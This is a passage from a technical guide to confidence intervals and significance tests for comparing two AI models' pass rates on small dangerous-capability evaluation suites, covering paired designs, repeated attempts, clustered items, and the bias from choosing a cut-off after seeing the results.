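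Another option is to put an interval on the odds ratio, A's odds of passing divided by B's. In the example it is (18/22)/(10/30) = 2.45. Its logarithm has a standard error of √(1/18 + 1/22 + 1/10 + 1/30) = 0.48. The interval for the ratio is 0.95 to 6.34, which includes 1, the value at which the models have equal odds of passing.

The gap implied by an odds ratio depends on B's pass rate. If the true ratio is 2.45, the gap is 1.4 points when B's true pass rate is 1%, 20 points when it is 25%, and 2.9 points when it is 95%. Using B's observed rate of 25% converts the ends of the ratio's interval into gaps of −0.9 and 42.9 points, but these form an interval for the gap only if B's true rate is known to be 25%. The gap can also mislead, because its importance depends on the baseline. *Two Proportions*, the manual for the statistics program NCSS, points out that a fall of 0.1 percentage points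 is trivial from a baseline of 40% but halves a risk of 0.2%. A team that cares about relative risk may therefore prefer a ratio, but it should not present an interval for the ratio as if it were one for the gap.

The remaining use of the logit is in logistic regression, which models the log-odds of passing as a sum of effects. The team estimates the gap by predicting every item's chance of being passed by A and by B, then averaging the differences. If the regression includes only which model made the attempt, the predictions are 45% and 25%. The usual formula for converting the standard error then gives √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n] for each model, so the result is again the Wald interval, −0.4 to 40.4 points. Regression improves on this only when it includes information about the items, such as an expert's difficulty rating. That can narrow the interval and correct for one model having received easier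 items, but each added effect has to be estimated from the same 28 passes.

### Zero passes and the added half

All three logit methods break down when a model passes none of its 40 items. Its log-odds are ln(0/40), which is minus infinity, and the standard error contains 1/0. The separate limits for that model become 0% to 100%, and the odds ratio has no finite interval. In a regression, the model's estimated effect moves towards minus infinity until the software stops iterating, usually with an enormous standard error. Yet the same regression can show almost no uncertainty about the pass rate, because p(1 − p)/n goes to zero along with p. The same problems occur when a model passes all 40 items, except that the log-odds go to plus infinity.

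The standard fix is to add 0.5 to every count of passes and failures. For a model with no passes in 40 attempts, this gives logit limits of 0.08% and 16.7%. The lower limit is above the observed rate of zero, and the upper limit is nearly twice the Wilson limit of 8.8%. The upper limit also depends heavily on the constant. Adding 1 instead of 0.5 lowers it to 15.1%, while replacing the zero with 0.01, which NCSS suggests for some other methods, would raise it to almost 100%.

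Suppose A passes 3 of 40 items and B passes none. With 0.5 added to each count of passes and failures, the combined logit limits give a very wide interval around the observed gap, from −9.8 to 21.8 points, while the regression, with model as its only predictor, gives −1.9 to 16.5, which is hardly wider than the Wald interval. The odds ratio is 7.6, with an interval from 0.38 to 151.

For odds ratios, the logit interval is better than this suggests. Agresti (1999), in *On Logit Confidence Intervals for the Odds Ratio with Small Samples*, found that it performs well even in small samples unless the association is very strong. Wu and Vos (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Two Proportions*, calculated coverage at 600 combinations of true values. With 30 items per model and no added constant, coverage for the odds ratio never fell below 94.3%, partly because they treated the infinite intervals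 from zero counts as covering the true value. Adding 0.5 made the intervals finite but lowered the worst coverage to 90.5%. Fagerland and colleagues found that the adjusted interval covers too rarely when the true odds ratio is above about 8. A ratio that large is a real possibility when a new model can do something its predecessor almost never could.

### Where the methods part

The table compares intervals for the gap in three situations with 40 items per model. The logit row combines separate limits for each model using Newcombe's rule, with 0.5 added only in the last two columns.

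| Interval (points) | 18 against 10 | 3 against 0 | 0 against 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.4 to 40.4 | −0.7 to 15.7 | 0 to 0 |
| Agresti–Caffo | −1.0 to 39.1 | −2.9 to 17.1 | −6.5 to 6.5 |
| Bayesian, uniform | −1.1 to 38.5 | −1.9 to 18.1 | −7.0 to 7.0 |
| Newcombe | −0.9 to 38.6 | −2.5 to 19.9 | −8.8 to 8.8 |
| Miettinen–Nurminen | −1.0 to 39.5 | −1.7 to 20.0 | −8.9 to 8.9 |
| Logit limits | −1.3 to 38.9 | −9.8 to 21.8 | −16.7 to 16.7 |

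With 18 passes against 10, the interval endpoints differ by at most two points between methods, and every interval includes zero. With 3 passes against 0, the upper endpoint ranges from 15.7 to 21.8 points. If a regulator had set a decision threshold at a gap of 18 points, that threshold would lie above the Wald and Agresti–Caffo intervals but within Newcombe's.

Suppose B can never pass and A's true pass rate is 6.6%. Both models then fail all 40 items 6.5% of the time. When they do, the Agresti–Caffo interval stops at 6.5 points and misses the true gap of 6.6 points, so its coverage in this setting is at most 93.5%. Newcombe's interval stops at 8.8 points in the same case, and a model with a true rate just above 8.8% would fail all 40 items only about 2.5% of the time.

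The methods also differ in how often their intervals exclude zero. With 4 passes against 0, Miettinen and Nurminen's interval excludes zero, but Newcombe's starts at −0.6 points and Agresti and Caffo's at −1.3. If both models' true pass rate is 6%, Miettinen and Nurminen's interval wrongly excludes zero 5.1% of the time, close to the intended 5%, and Newcombe's does so 2.0% of the time. Newcombe's interval is therefore more conservative than it needs to be when both models have the same low pass rate, and a team using it would need stronger evidence to conclude that one of them has started to succeed.

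In AISI's earlier test, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. The Wald interval for the difference excludes zero, but the Newcombe (−3.8 to 60.3 points), Agresti–Caffo (−5.9 to 55.9), Bayesian and Miettinen–Nurminen intervals all include it. Ten attempts per model were too few to establish a difference based on completed attacks alone.

### Average coverage and worst-case coverage

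The best-known comparison is Newcombe's, from 1998. Peer and Azriel describe how Newcombe tested eleven methods, including the Wald interval and Miettinen and Nurminen's, on average coverage, minimum coverage and how often they missed. According to Krishnamoorthy and Zhang, Newcombe concluded that the new interval was simple to use and about as good as others that were much harder to compute. This conclusion is worth checking against later work because Newcombe invented the recommended method.

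Later studies mostly agree. Reed plotted coverage with one true pass rate fixed at 30%, for 20 items per model and for 20 against 10. The Newcombe and Agresti–Caffo intervals stayed near 95% coverage throughout, and Reed recommended either. But the plots cover only some of the possible settings, and none in which both models have pass rates near zero.

Peer and Azriel drew 40,000 pairs of true pass rates evenly from 0% to 100% and computed each method's coverage at every pair. Their results below are for 95% intervals with 10 items per model. The average length gives equal weight to all 121 possible pairs of pass counts.

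| Interval | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Pairs with coverage below 94% | Average length (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 89.2% | 4.3% | 99.2% | 64.9 |
| Newcombe | 95.4% | 83.5% | 20.7% | 65.4 |
| Agresti–Caffo | 96.0% | 90.7% | 5.3% | 67.3 |
| Exact, Agresti–Min | 96.5% | 93.6% | 0.03% | 70.0 |

Newcombe's interval has almost exactly the right average coverage and is hardly longer than the Wald interval, so most of its improvement comes from placing that width better. However, its coverage is below 94% for a fifth of the pairs. Agresti and Caffo's interval is 3% longer and falls short much less often. Agresti and Min's is 7% longer than Newcombe's and almost never falls short. Its lowest coverage should in theory be 95%, but it was 93.6% because the computer tested gaps and pass rates only in steps of 0.1 points. With samples of 9 and 6, and of 14 and 7, the three improved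 methods ranked in the same order on both average and lowest coverage.

With more items, typical coverage is good for all the improved methods. Krishnamoorthy and Zhang's calculations for 30 and 35 items give a median coverage of 95.0% for Newcombe's interval and 95.1% for Miettinen and Nurminen's. Both had coverage above 94% at about 95% of the pairs of true rates, with lows of 89.3% for Newcombe's and 91.0% for Miettinen and Nurminen's. Wu and Vos, with 30 items per model, found lows of 90.3% for Newcombe's interval and 93.8% for Agresti and Caffo's. Coverage of the exact interval in SAS never fell below 95.2%, but its median was 98.4%, so the interval was usually wider than necessary.

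Newcombe's worst-case coverage hardly improves with more items, despite an apparent rise from 83.5% with 10 items to about 90% with 30. If A passes every item and B's true pass rate is 0.44%, the true gap is 99.56 points. With 40 items, B passes at least one 16.2% of the time. When B passes exactly one, Newcombe's interval ends at 99.557 points, just below the true gap. Coverage is therefore 83.8%. The same happens with any number of items when B's expected number of passes is just below 0.18. Adding items only shrinks the region of pass rates where this happens, and studies that sample 10,000 pairs or a coarse grid can easily overlook it.

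This failure is rarely serious, because the interval misses the true gap by a tiny fraction of a point. It arises when a new model solves everything and the old one solves almost nothing, which does happen. In AISI's test on the simulated company network, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 runs and failed them all, Newcombe's interval for the gap would be 65.7 to 100 points, and Agresti and Caffo's would be 66.6 to 100 after being cut off at 100.

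Newcombe's, Miettinen and Nurminen's, and Agresti and Caffo's intervals all have about 95% coverage on average, and the Bayesian interval does by construction if pass rates are evenly spread. None of these four guarantees 95% coverage at every pair of true rates; only exact intervals do.

### Which interval to use

Fagerland and colleagues recommend Agresti and Min's exact interval when each sample has fewer than 30 observations, and Newcombe's interval for larger samples. They consider Agresti and Caffo's interval a good alternative in both cases. These recommendations are a sound starting point for dangerous-capability suites, with some changes for pass rates near zero.

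With 10 to 30 items per model, Agresti and Min's interval is the best choice, whatever the pass rates. Its extra width is small compared with the roughly 65 points that an interval from any method spans with 10 items. In 2011 StatXact was the only standard package that offered it, and Peer and Azriel had to write their own code, but the calculation is not difficult for a computer at these sample sizes. For a team that can't run it, Agresti and Caffo's interval is a better fallback than Newcombe's because it is more reliable in the smallest samples.

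With 30 to a few hundred items and at least five or so passes and failures for each model, Newcombe's interval is a good default. It works with unequal sample sizes, and an outsider can compute it from two published pass counts with only a calculator. Miettinen and Nurminen's interval is just as good, and preferable when the team also reports a significance test. Fagerland and colleagues consider the Wald interval acceptable from 100 observations per sample, but that is true only when pass rates are not close to zero, and there is little reason to switch to it.

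When either model has fewer than about five passes, Agresti and Min's exact interval is again the safest choice, even with 40 items or more, because the average coverage of the other methods is little indication of their coverage when passes are this few. Newcombe's interval is the best simple substitute if both pass rates are near zero. If one model passes nearly everything and the other nearly nothing, Agresti and Caffo's is safer. Logit limits with an added 0.5 are a poor choice in all these cases.

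The team should choose its method before it sees the results. With 4 passes against 0, it could get a significant difference by choosing Miettinen and Nurminen's interval or avoid one by choosing Newcombe's. A rule set in advance, such as "Agresti–Min if either model has fewer than five passes or failures, otherwise Newcombe", limits that freedom, but the team then has to calculate the coverage of the combined procedure itself. Using the exact interval throughout avoids the problem but makes the interval slightly wider.

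## Intervals when both models attempt the same items

The intervals described so far treat the two models' results as separate samples. In the running example, both models attempted the same 40 items, which usually makes the gap more certain than those intervals indicate. B often fails the items that A fails. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy items, both pass rates go up and the gap barely changes.

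### The paired Wald interval

At cut-off 7, the 40 items divide as follows.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| A fails | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

If the models' successes were unrelated, one would expect them to share about 18 × 10/40 = 4.5 passes. They share 8.

A paired analysis uses the difference between the models on each item, which is +1, −1 or 0. The mean of the 40 differences is the gap, 20 points. Their variance is (10 + 2)/40 − 0.20² = 0.26, so the standard error is √(0.26/40), or 8.1 points. The paired Wald interval is therefore 20 ± 15.8, or 4.2 to 35.8 points, which excludes zero, while the unpaired Wald interval from the same data is −0.4 to 40.4 points, which does not.

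The two calculations differ by a covariance term:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The unpaired formula uses only the first two terms, 0.2475 + 0.1875 = 0.435. The covariance is the share of items that both models pass minus the product of their pass rates, 0.20 − 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.0875. Subtracting it twice from 0.435 gives 0.26.

The 28 items on which the models agree all score zero, whether both passed or both failed. If both models had passed the 20 items that they both failed, their pass rates would be 95% and 75%, but the gap and the paired interval would stay the same. The unpaired half-width would fall from 20.4 to 15.0 points, although the data would be no more informative about the gap. The number of items on which they agree still matters because it counts toward the total. A 10-to-2 split among 400 items would be a gap of only 2 points.

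An outsider who knows only the two pass counts can't compute the paired interval. With 18 and 10 passes, the paired half-width could be anywhere from 25.2 points, if the models passed none of the same items, to 12.4 points, if they shared 10. The unpaired interval is too narrow if the models tend to succeed on different items. Developers could remove this uncertainty by publishing the four counts in the table.

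In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the variance of the paired difference was usually close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's pass rate. This formula gives a rough estimate when the counts are unavailable. In the running example, A's rate gives 0.2475, close to the actual 0.26, but B's rate gives only 0.1875, so the rule is less useful when the two rates are far apart.

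Pairing can greatly reduce the number of items needed to detect a gap between two models. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) calculated this number for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. In the running example, the ratio is 0.435/0.26, or about 1.7.

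By the same formula, a team needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.26/0.20², or about 51 items, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 20 points at this variance. With 40 items the chance is about 70%. Kotawala also warns that common power calculators make it easy to underestimate the sample size. A planner who takes the per-model sample size for separate samples and multiplies it by one minus the correlation can get half the number of items needed. With pass rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, three of five tools led to 515 items when the correct number was 1,028.

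### McNemar's test

The standard significance test for paired passes and failures, published by Quinn McNemar in 1947, uses only the discordant items. If the models have equal pass rates, each discordant item is as likely to favour A as B. For a 10 to 2 split, the test statistic is (10 − 2)/√12 = 2.31, which gives a p-value of 0.021.

That p-value relies on a normal approximation. The exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities of every split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, and gives 0.039. The mid-p version, a compromise, counts only half the probability of splits exactly as uneven as 10 to 2, and gives 0.022.

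The versions can disagree when there are few discordant items. If every discordant item favours A, the result becomes significant at four items under the normal approximation, five under the mid-p version and six under the exact version. The versions can also disagree on a large benchmark if the result is borderline. Kotawala describes two models separated by 0.46 points on 10,042 items, where the normal approximation gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054.

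Arawjo recommends the mid-p version for pass/fail data from small suites. In simulations with 20 to 100 items, the exact test gave false positives in 1.0% of comparisons between equal models and the mid-p version in 1.9%, both well below the permitted 5%. The mid-p version detected 33.2% of the real differences, against 28.4% for the exact test. Its false-positive rate exceeded 5% in some settings, reaching 7.7% in the worst.

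### Better paired intervals

The paired Wald interval has the same weakness as the unpaired one. Its standard error is calculated from the number of items that only one model passes, so the interval has zero width when there are no such items. The remedies are similar to those for separate samples.

Bonett and Price's 2012 interval adds one item to "A only" and one to "B only", then applies the paired Wald formula to the resulting 42 items. The counts become 11 and 3, the adjusted gap is 8/42 = 19.0 points, and its standard error is √[(14/42 − 0.190²)/42] = 8.4 points. The interval runs from 2.6 to 35.5 points. The method is the paired counterpart of Agresti and Caffo's and is just as easy to compute by hand.

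Newcombe's paired interval again combines the Wilson limits of the two pass rates, but allows for the correlation φ between the models' results. The lower end is

gap − √[(p̂A − lA)² + (uB − p̂B)² − 2φ(p̂A − lA)(uB − p̂B)]

and the upper end uses the opposite limits in the same way. In the example, φ = (8 × 20 − 10 × 2)/√(18 × 22 × 10 × 30) = 0.41, which gives 3.9 to 34.6 points. Small samples can exaggerate the correlation, so Newcombe recommended subtracting half the number of items from the top of the fraction when it is positive, without letting it fall below zero. That lowers φ to 0.35 and widens the interval to 3.1 to 35.3.

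Tango's interval, from 1998, is the paired version of Miettinen and Nurminen's. For each candidate gap D, it finds the value q for the probability of "B only" that fits the data best. Writing b and c for the numbers of "A only" and "B only" items, it then computes

T(D) = (b − c − nD)/√{n[2q + D(1 − D)]}

and keeps every D for which T(D) lies between −1.96 and 1.96. The part in square brackets is the variance that a single item's difference would have if the true gap were D. The value q solves a quadratic equation, 2nq² + [(2n − b + c)D − (b + c)]q − cD(1 − D) = 0, so a spreadsheet can find the interval, which is 3.5 to 36.6 points in the example. At D = 0, T is exactly McNemar's statistic of 2.31. Tango's interval therefore excludes zero whenever the normal-approximation version of McNemar's test is significant, and only then.

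A logit variant calculates the interval for ln[(1 + d)/(1 − d)], where d is the gap, and then converts the ends back. The transformed gap can take any value, but the converted ends always lie between −1 and 1, so the interval cannot include an impossible gap. In the example, the transformed gap is ln(1.2/0.8) = 0.405, and its standard error is 2/(1 − d²) times the original one, or 0.168. Converting the ends back gives an interval of 3.8 to 35.2 points. But the method still uses the Wald standard error, so its interval also has zero width when there are no discordant items.

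The table compares the intervals for three splits of the discordant items, each with 40 items in total. In the last two columns, the two models never pass the same item.

| Interval (points) | 10 for A, 2 for B | 3 for A, 0 for B | No discordant items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired Wald | −0.4 to 40.4 | −0.7 to 15.7 | 0 to 0 |
| Paired Wald | 4.2 to 35.8 | −0.7 to 15.7 | 0 to 0 |
| Transformed gap | 3.8 to 35.2 | −0.7 to 15.6 | 0 to 0 |
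| Bonett–Price | 2.6 to 35.5 | −3.1 to 17.4 | −6.6 to 6.6 |
| Newcombe, paired | 3.1 to 35.3 | −2.5 to 19.9 | −8.8 to 8.8 |
| Tango | 3.5 to 36.6 | −1.9 to 19.9 | −8.8 to 8.8 |

Pairing doesn't change the Wald interval in the middle column, because B fails every item and the covariance between its results and A's is therefore zero. Using the same items to compare a new model with one that always fails doesn't improve precision, but it does ensure that neither model gets easier items.

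### How the paired intervals perform

Arawjo tested all of these intervals except the plain paired Wald and the transformed gap on simulated and real pass/fail data with 15, 30, 50, 80 and 100 items. The simulations covered pass rates from 2% to 98%, several strengths of correlation within items, and true differences from none to moderate. For the real data, Arawjo drew random subsets from large benchmarks and treated the gap on the full benchmark as the true gap. Each setting was repeated 300 times.

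| Interval | Average coverage, simulated | Lowest coverage, simulated | Average width, simulated (points) | Coverage, real data, 15 items | Coverage, real data, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired Wald | 91.7% | 15.0% | 28.3 | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 18.6 | 83.0% | 95.5% |
| Newcombe, paired | 97.8% | 91.0% | 27.4 | 97.6% | 96.7% |
| Tango | 97.1% | 90.3% | 28.0 | 97.9% | 96.0% |
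| Bonett–Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 26.1 | 98.2% | 96.8% |
| Bayesian, paired | 97.4% | 89.0% | 26.7 | 97.1% | 96.2% |

Arawjo recommends Bonett and Price's interval, as Fagerland and colleagues did in earlier work on paired proportions. A modified version of an interval by May and Johnson was about 18% narrower in the simulations. Its coverage averaged 96.2% but fell to 80% in one setting, which Arawjo considered too low to justify the narrower interval.

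The bootstrap's figures depend heavily on which settings the simulations include. On real data, its coverage was 83% with 15 items and 95.5% with 100. The simulations added twelve deliberately lopsided settings, in which nearly all the discordant items favour one model. In one of them, A passes almost nothing and B passes 38% of items. In another, both models pass 90% of items, B alone passes 8%, and both fail the rest. The ordinary simulated settings also include pass rates of 2% and 98%, where small suites often contain no discordant items and the bootstrap interval has zero width.

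One can check the second lopsided setting with a binomial calculation for a suite of 40 items. There are no discordant items 3.6% of the time and exactly one 12.4% of the time. The paired Wald interval misses the true gap of 8 points in both cases, and its overall coverage is 83.7%. Bonett and Price's interval misses the gap when there are no discordant items but contains it when there is one, and its overall coverage is 96.3%.

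When both models pass a fair share of the items on an ordinary benchmark, the real-data columns are the better guide, and using the bootstrap does little harm with 100 items. Dangerous-capability tests, such as AISI's simulated company network, look more like the lopsided settings. A team can't assume its suite will resemble Arawjo's real data, which came from general benchmarks and included several small models.

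By contrast, the unpaired Wald interval is too wide on real data because it ignores the positive correlation between the models' results. Its coverage rises to 98.5% with 100 items. In simulations, however, its coverage falls as low as 15%, so the extra width does not guarantee adequate coverage.

The results do not clearly separate the four better methods. With 300 repetitions, the estimated coverage of an interval whose true coverage is 95% will range from about 92.5% to 97.5% in a single setting. Across hundreds of settings, the lowest estimate would probably be near 91% by chance alone. The differences between 91.7%, 91.0% and 90.3% are therefore too small to rank Bonett–Price, Newcombe and Tango.

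The intervals differ more in how often they detect a real difference. In the simulations, Tango's interval excluded zero in 25.8% of comparisons between models that truly differed, Newcombe's in 22.9%, and Bonett and Price's in 20.4%. When the models were equal, Tango's excluded zero 2.3% of the time and Bonett and Price's 1.2%. Bonett and Price's interval is a good default for estimating the size of the gap. Tango's is better if the main worry is missing a new capability, or if the team also reports McNemar's test.

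### The case for a Bayesian interval

Bowyer and colleagues ran their own paired experiment and reached a different recommendation. They drew both models' true pass rates uniformly between 0% and 100%, and a correlation that was positive about four times in five. For each item they then drew a pair of correlated normal values, and each model passed if its value was above zero. With few items, the methods based on the central limit theorem and the bootstrap had coverage far below target, while a Bayesian method that modelled the correlation did well. They recommended this Bayesian method and described a simpler Bayesian interval that ignores pairing as a reasonable alternative.

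The experiment is good evidence against the paired Wald interval, but it did not test the Bonett-Price, Tango or Newcombe intervals. It also favoured the Bayesian method, whose assumptions about pass rates and correlation matched those used to generate the data. When Bowyer and colleagues reran their experiments with mismatched assumptions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as those based on the central limit theorem.

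In Arawjo's tests, the Bayesian paired interval had similar average coverage to the others and slightly worse coverage in its worst setting. It also deteriorated beyond about 125 items, probably because of how it is computed. The method draws 10,000 candidate sets of pass rates and correlations before using the data, then weights each set by how well it fits. With more items, fewer candidates fit well, and the interval depends on only a handful of them. More draws or a better algorithm should fix this. For 40 items, the Bayesian interval is a sound choice, but it takes more work than Bonett and Price's and has no clear advantage in coverage.

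### Several attempts at each item

Evaluators often let a model attempt each item several times. Ten attempts at each of 40 items give 400 results, but not 400 independent observations, because a model that fails an item once will probably fail it again. If ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same item, n items with m attempts each are worth

nm/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent results. Arawjo measured a median within-item correlation of about 0.75 on real benchmark results. With that value, the 400 attempts are worth 400/7.75, or about 52. Even with unlimited attempts the number could not exceed 40/0.75, about 53. An analyst who used 400 in the Wald formula would get an interval for a model's pass rate that was less than 40% of the correct width.

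*EpiBench* (Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 106 biological data-analysis problems, with three attempts at each. The best system passed 143 of 318 attempts, or 45.0%. It passed 36 problems on all three attempts, 13 on two, 9 on one and 48 on none, which implies a within-item correlation of about 0.72. Treating the attempts as independent would give an interval of 39.5% to 50.4%. The published interval is wider, at 36.3% to 53.7%, because the paper averaged the three attempts at each problem and computed the interval from those 106 averages.

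The headline error bars in *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) treat attempts as independent. The benchmark has 56 research tasks with three attempts each. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46 of 168 attempts, reported as 27.4% ± 6.7 points, and passed 25 of the tasks at least once. Given those counts, an interval computed from task averages would be about ±8 to ±10 points, depending on how the passes are spread over the tasks. The paper also reports separate intervals from a bootstrap over tasks, which allow for correlation between attempts at the same task. Those intervals are the right ones for judging how the model would do on other tasks.

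To compare two models with repeated attempts, the team should average each model's attempts at an item, subtract B's average from A's, and treat the resulting 40 differences as the data. Matching A's first attempt with B's serves no purpose, since they have only the item in common. The interval is the mean difference plus or minus about 2.02 standard errors, where 2.02 is the multiplier from Student's t-distribution for 40 values.

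When scores are averaged over repeated attempts, the differences can take values such as 0.3, so the formulas of Bonett and Price, Newcombe and Tango no longer apply directly. Arawjo's software includes a version of Bonett and Price's interval for repeated attempts, but Arawjo has not yet published tests of it. For scores that vary continuously between 0 and 1, Arawjo recommends a t-interval computed on a logit scale. In simulations, its coverage was 95.0% on average and 86.7% in its worst setting. The ordinary t-interval had almost the same coverage, at 94.9% and 86.7%. Both intervals are reasonable for averaged attempts unless most of the differences are exactly zero.

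### How much extra attempts help

The calculation that reduced 400 attempts to 52 applies to a single model's pass rate. Extra attempts often improve the estimate of the gap more, because subtracting one model's results from the other's on the same items removes much of the variation in item difficulty.

Wang calls variance between runs "prediction noise" and variance between items "data noise". After subtracting one model's results from the other's, Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a mathematics benchmark for which Wang had 1,000 answers per question, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise, so data noise was at most a fifth of the total variance. If it is a fifth, repeated differences on an item have a correlation of 0.2, and ten attempts at each of 40 items are worth about 143 single comparisons instead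 of 52.

The table applies this to the running example, giving the half-width of the interval under two assumptions about how much of the variance is data noise. The total variance is 0.26 throughout, the multiplier is 1.96, and both models make the same number of attempts at each item. The columns for "these items" give the half-width when the team cares only about the gap on the 40 items.

| Attempts per item | Pool, half data noise | These items, half data noise | Pool, one-fifth data noise | These items, one-fifth data noise |
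|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.8 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 6.5 | 10.8 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 11.7 | 3.5 | 8.4 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 11.3 | 1.6 | 7.3 | 2.0 |

When data noise is half the total, going from one attempt to three gives most of the available improvement. Going from 10 attempts to 50 in that case narrows the interval for the pool by less than half a percentage point on each side and costs five times as much to run. When data noise is only a fifth of the total, more attempts are worth paying for.

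Pairing and averaging work best together. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by about 12 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison of single attempts. Either pairing or averaging lowers this to 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4. Averaging also leaves the expected pass rate unchanged. Other ways of reducing prediction noise, such as making the model's sampling less random or taking a majority vote over several answers, can change the pass rate.

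These results may not apply to a dangerous-capability suite. Wang studied larger benchmarks and used a normal approximation meant for more than about 100 questions. Data noise may also be a larger share of the total when one model has gained an ability that the other lacks. If A always solves the same 15 of the 40 items and B never solves any, repeated attempts will give the same results, and only new items can narrow the interval. A team can check whether its results vary between attempts by running three attempts on every item before deciding whether to pay for more attempts.

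### Related items

Items can also be related to each other. In OpenAI's 156-question troubleshooting suite, for example, a model that misunderstands one protocol may get all three questions about it wrong.

The usual correction is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of items in the same group. If Dᵢ is the difference on item i and D̄ is the mean difference,

SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (Dᵢ − D̄)(Dⱼ − D̄), summed over ordered pairs of different items in the same group.

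If related items tend to favour the same model, the extra terms are mostly positive and the interval widens.

Suppose the 40 items in the running example are 20 pairs of closely related tasks. In the worst case, each model passes both tasks or fails both tasks in every pair. The ten discordant items that A passed then make up five pairs, and the two that B passed make up one. The clustered variance is exactly double the ordinary one, so the standard error rises from 8.1 to 11.4 points and the interval becomes −2.3 to 42.3, which includes zero. If the 12 discordant items all came from different pairs, the clustered formula would give a standard error of 7.4 points, slightly below the ordinary one. The true standard error may be higher, because an estimate based on 20 groups is uncertain.

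Grouping also matters on large benchmarks. Kotawala examined the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Assuming the questions were independent, the benchmark was too small to detect four of the nine gaps reliably. After allowing for correlation within subjects, it was too small for six, and detecting two of those six would have required more than three times as many questions.

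The clustered standard error is not enough in small suites. Bowyer and colleagues simulated groups of questions whose difficulty varied from group to group, and measured coverage for a single model's pass rate. With little data, both the ordinary and the clustered intervals fell short of their target coverage. Only a Bayesian interval from a statistical model that let difficulty vary by group had the right coverage, although that model again matched the process that generated the data. They knew of no ready-made frequentist method for the problem.

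A simple and cautious approach for 40 items is to average the differences within each group of related items, treat each group as one item, and use the t multiplier for that number of groups. With 20 groups of two, the multiplier is 2.09. This approach loses little precision if related items behave alike. The team should define the groups before it sees the results, because items can look related afterwards merely because the same model passed them.

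### When only these items matter

If a team cares only about the items in its evaluation and not a wider pool, the interval needs to account only for prediction noise. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are all published in advance. A safety team might be in this position if its suite included every pathogen it was worried about.

With m attempts per item by each model, the squared standard error for the gap on these items is

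(1/n²) × Σ [âᵢ(1 − âᵢ) + b̂ᵢ(1 − b̂ᵢ)]/(m − 1), summed over the n items,

where âᵢ and b̂ᵢ are the shares of attempts at item i that A and B pass. Grouping no longer matters if each run is independent of the others, because the items are fixed. The formula can't be used with one attempt per item, when m − 1 is zero. The ordinary paired interval is then the fallback, although it is usually too wide.

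In *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*, Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) report intervals of this kind for small coding models, and state that they do not cover uncertainty about the choice of tasks. With 16 attempts at each HumanEval problem, their main model scored 69.3% ± 1.0 points. An interval for the wider pool of similar problems, worked back from that half-width, would be about ±6 points. Both intervals are correct, but a reader who mistook the first for the second would think the score about six times as precise as it is.

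The fixed-item formula also has the Wald interval's weakness near 0% and 100%. If a model fails an item in all ten attempts, that item adds nothing to the standard error, although a model with a 10% chance of success would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time. On a suite where both models fail most items, nearly every term in the sum can be zero. The interval will then be far too narrow, however many items the suite has.

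## Choosing the cut-off by looking at the gap

All the intervals so far were calculated as if the team had fixed cut-off 7 before seeing any results. Suppose instead that the team worked out the gap at each cut-off from 5 to 9 and reported cut-off 7 because it had the largest gap, 20 points.

Each observed gap is the pool gap at that cut-off plus an error that depends on which items the suite happened to include and how the runs turned out. By picking the largest gap, the team tends to pick a cut-off where the error favours A. The reported gap is therefore too large on average, and an ordinary 95% interval around it can miss the pool gap far more than 5% of the time. The problem is worst when scores are so fine-grained that the team can put the cut-off almost anywhere.

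### The largest gap between identical models

Suppose A and B are equally capable, each attempts 40 separate items, and no two scores are tied. We sort all 80 scores from highest to lowest and keep a running total down the list, adding 1 for each of A's scores and subtracting 1 for each of B's. If we place the cut-off at any point in the list, the running total there divided by 40 is A's pass rate minus B's. The largest gap over all cut-offs is therefore the highest running total divided by 40, which is the one-sided two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.

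Since the models are identical, every ordering of the A's and B's is equally likely, so one can find the distribution of the largest gap by counting. Take any ordering in which the total reaches k, and swap the A's and B's that come after the first time it does. With n items per model, this produces an ordering of n + k A's and n − k B's, and each such ordering arises exactly once. Therefore

P(largest gap ≥ k/n) = C(2n, n − k) / C(2n, n).

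If two equally good models are each tested on 40 items, model A leads by at least 20 percentage points at some cut-off 20% of the time. This happens only about 5% of the time at a single cut-off fixed in advance, where both models are expected to pass half their items.

Adding up these probabilities for k = 1 to n and dividing by n gives the average largest gap. For large n, the probability that the largest gap is at least g is close to exp(−ng²). The area under that curve, ½√(π/n) or about 0.627 × √(2/n), approximates the average.

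| Items per model | Average largest gap, quick formula (points) | Average largest gap, exact (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14.0 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| 400 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

These figures assume the team looks only for cut-offs where A is ahead. If it instead reports the largest gap in either direction, the average gap with 40 items rises to about 18 points.

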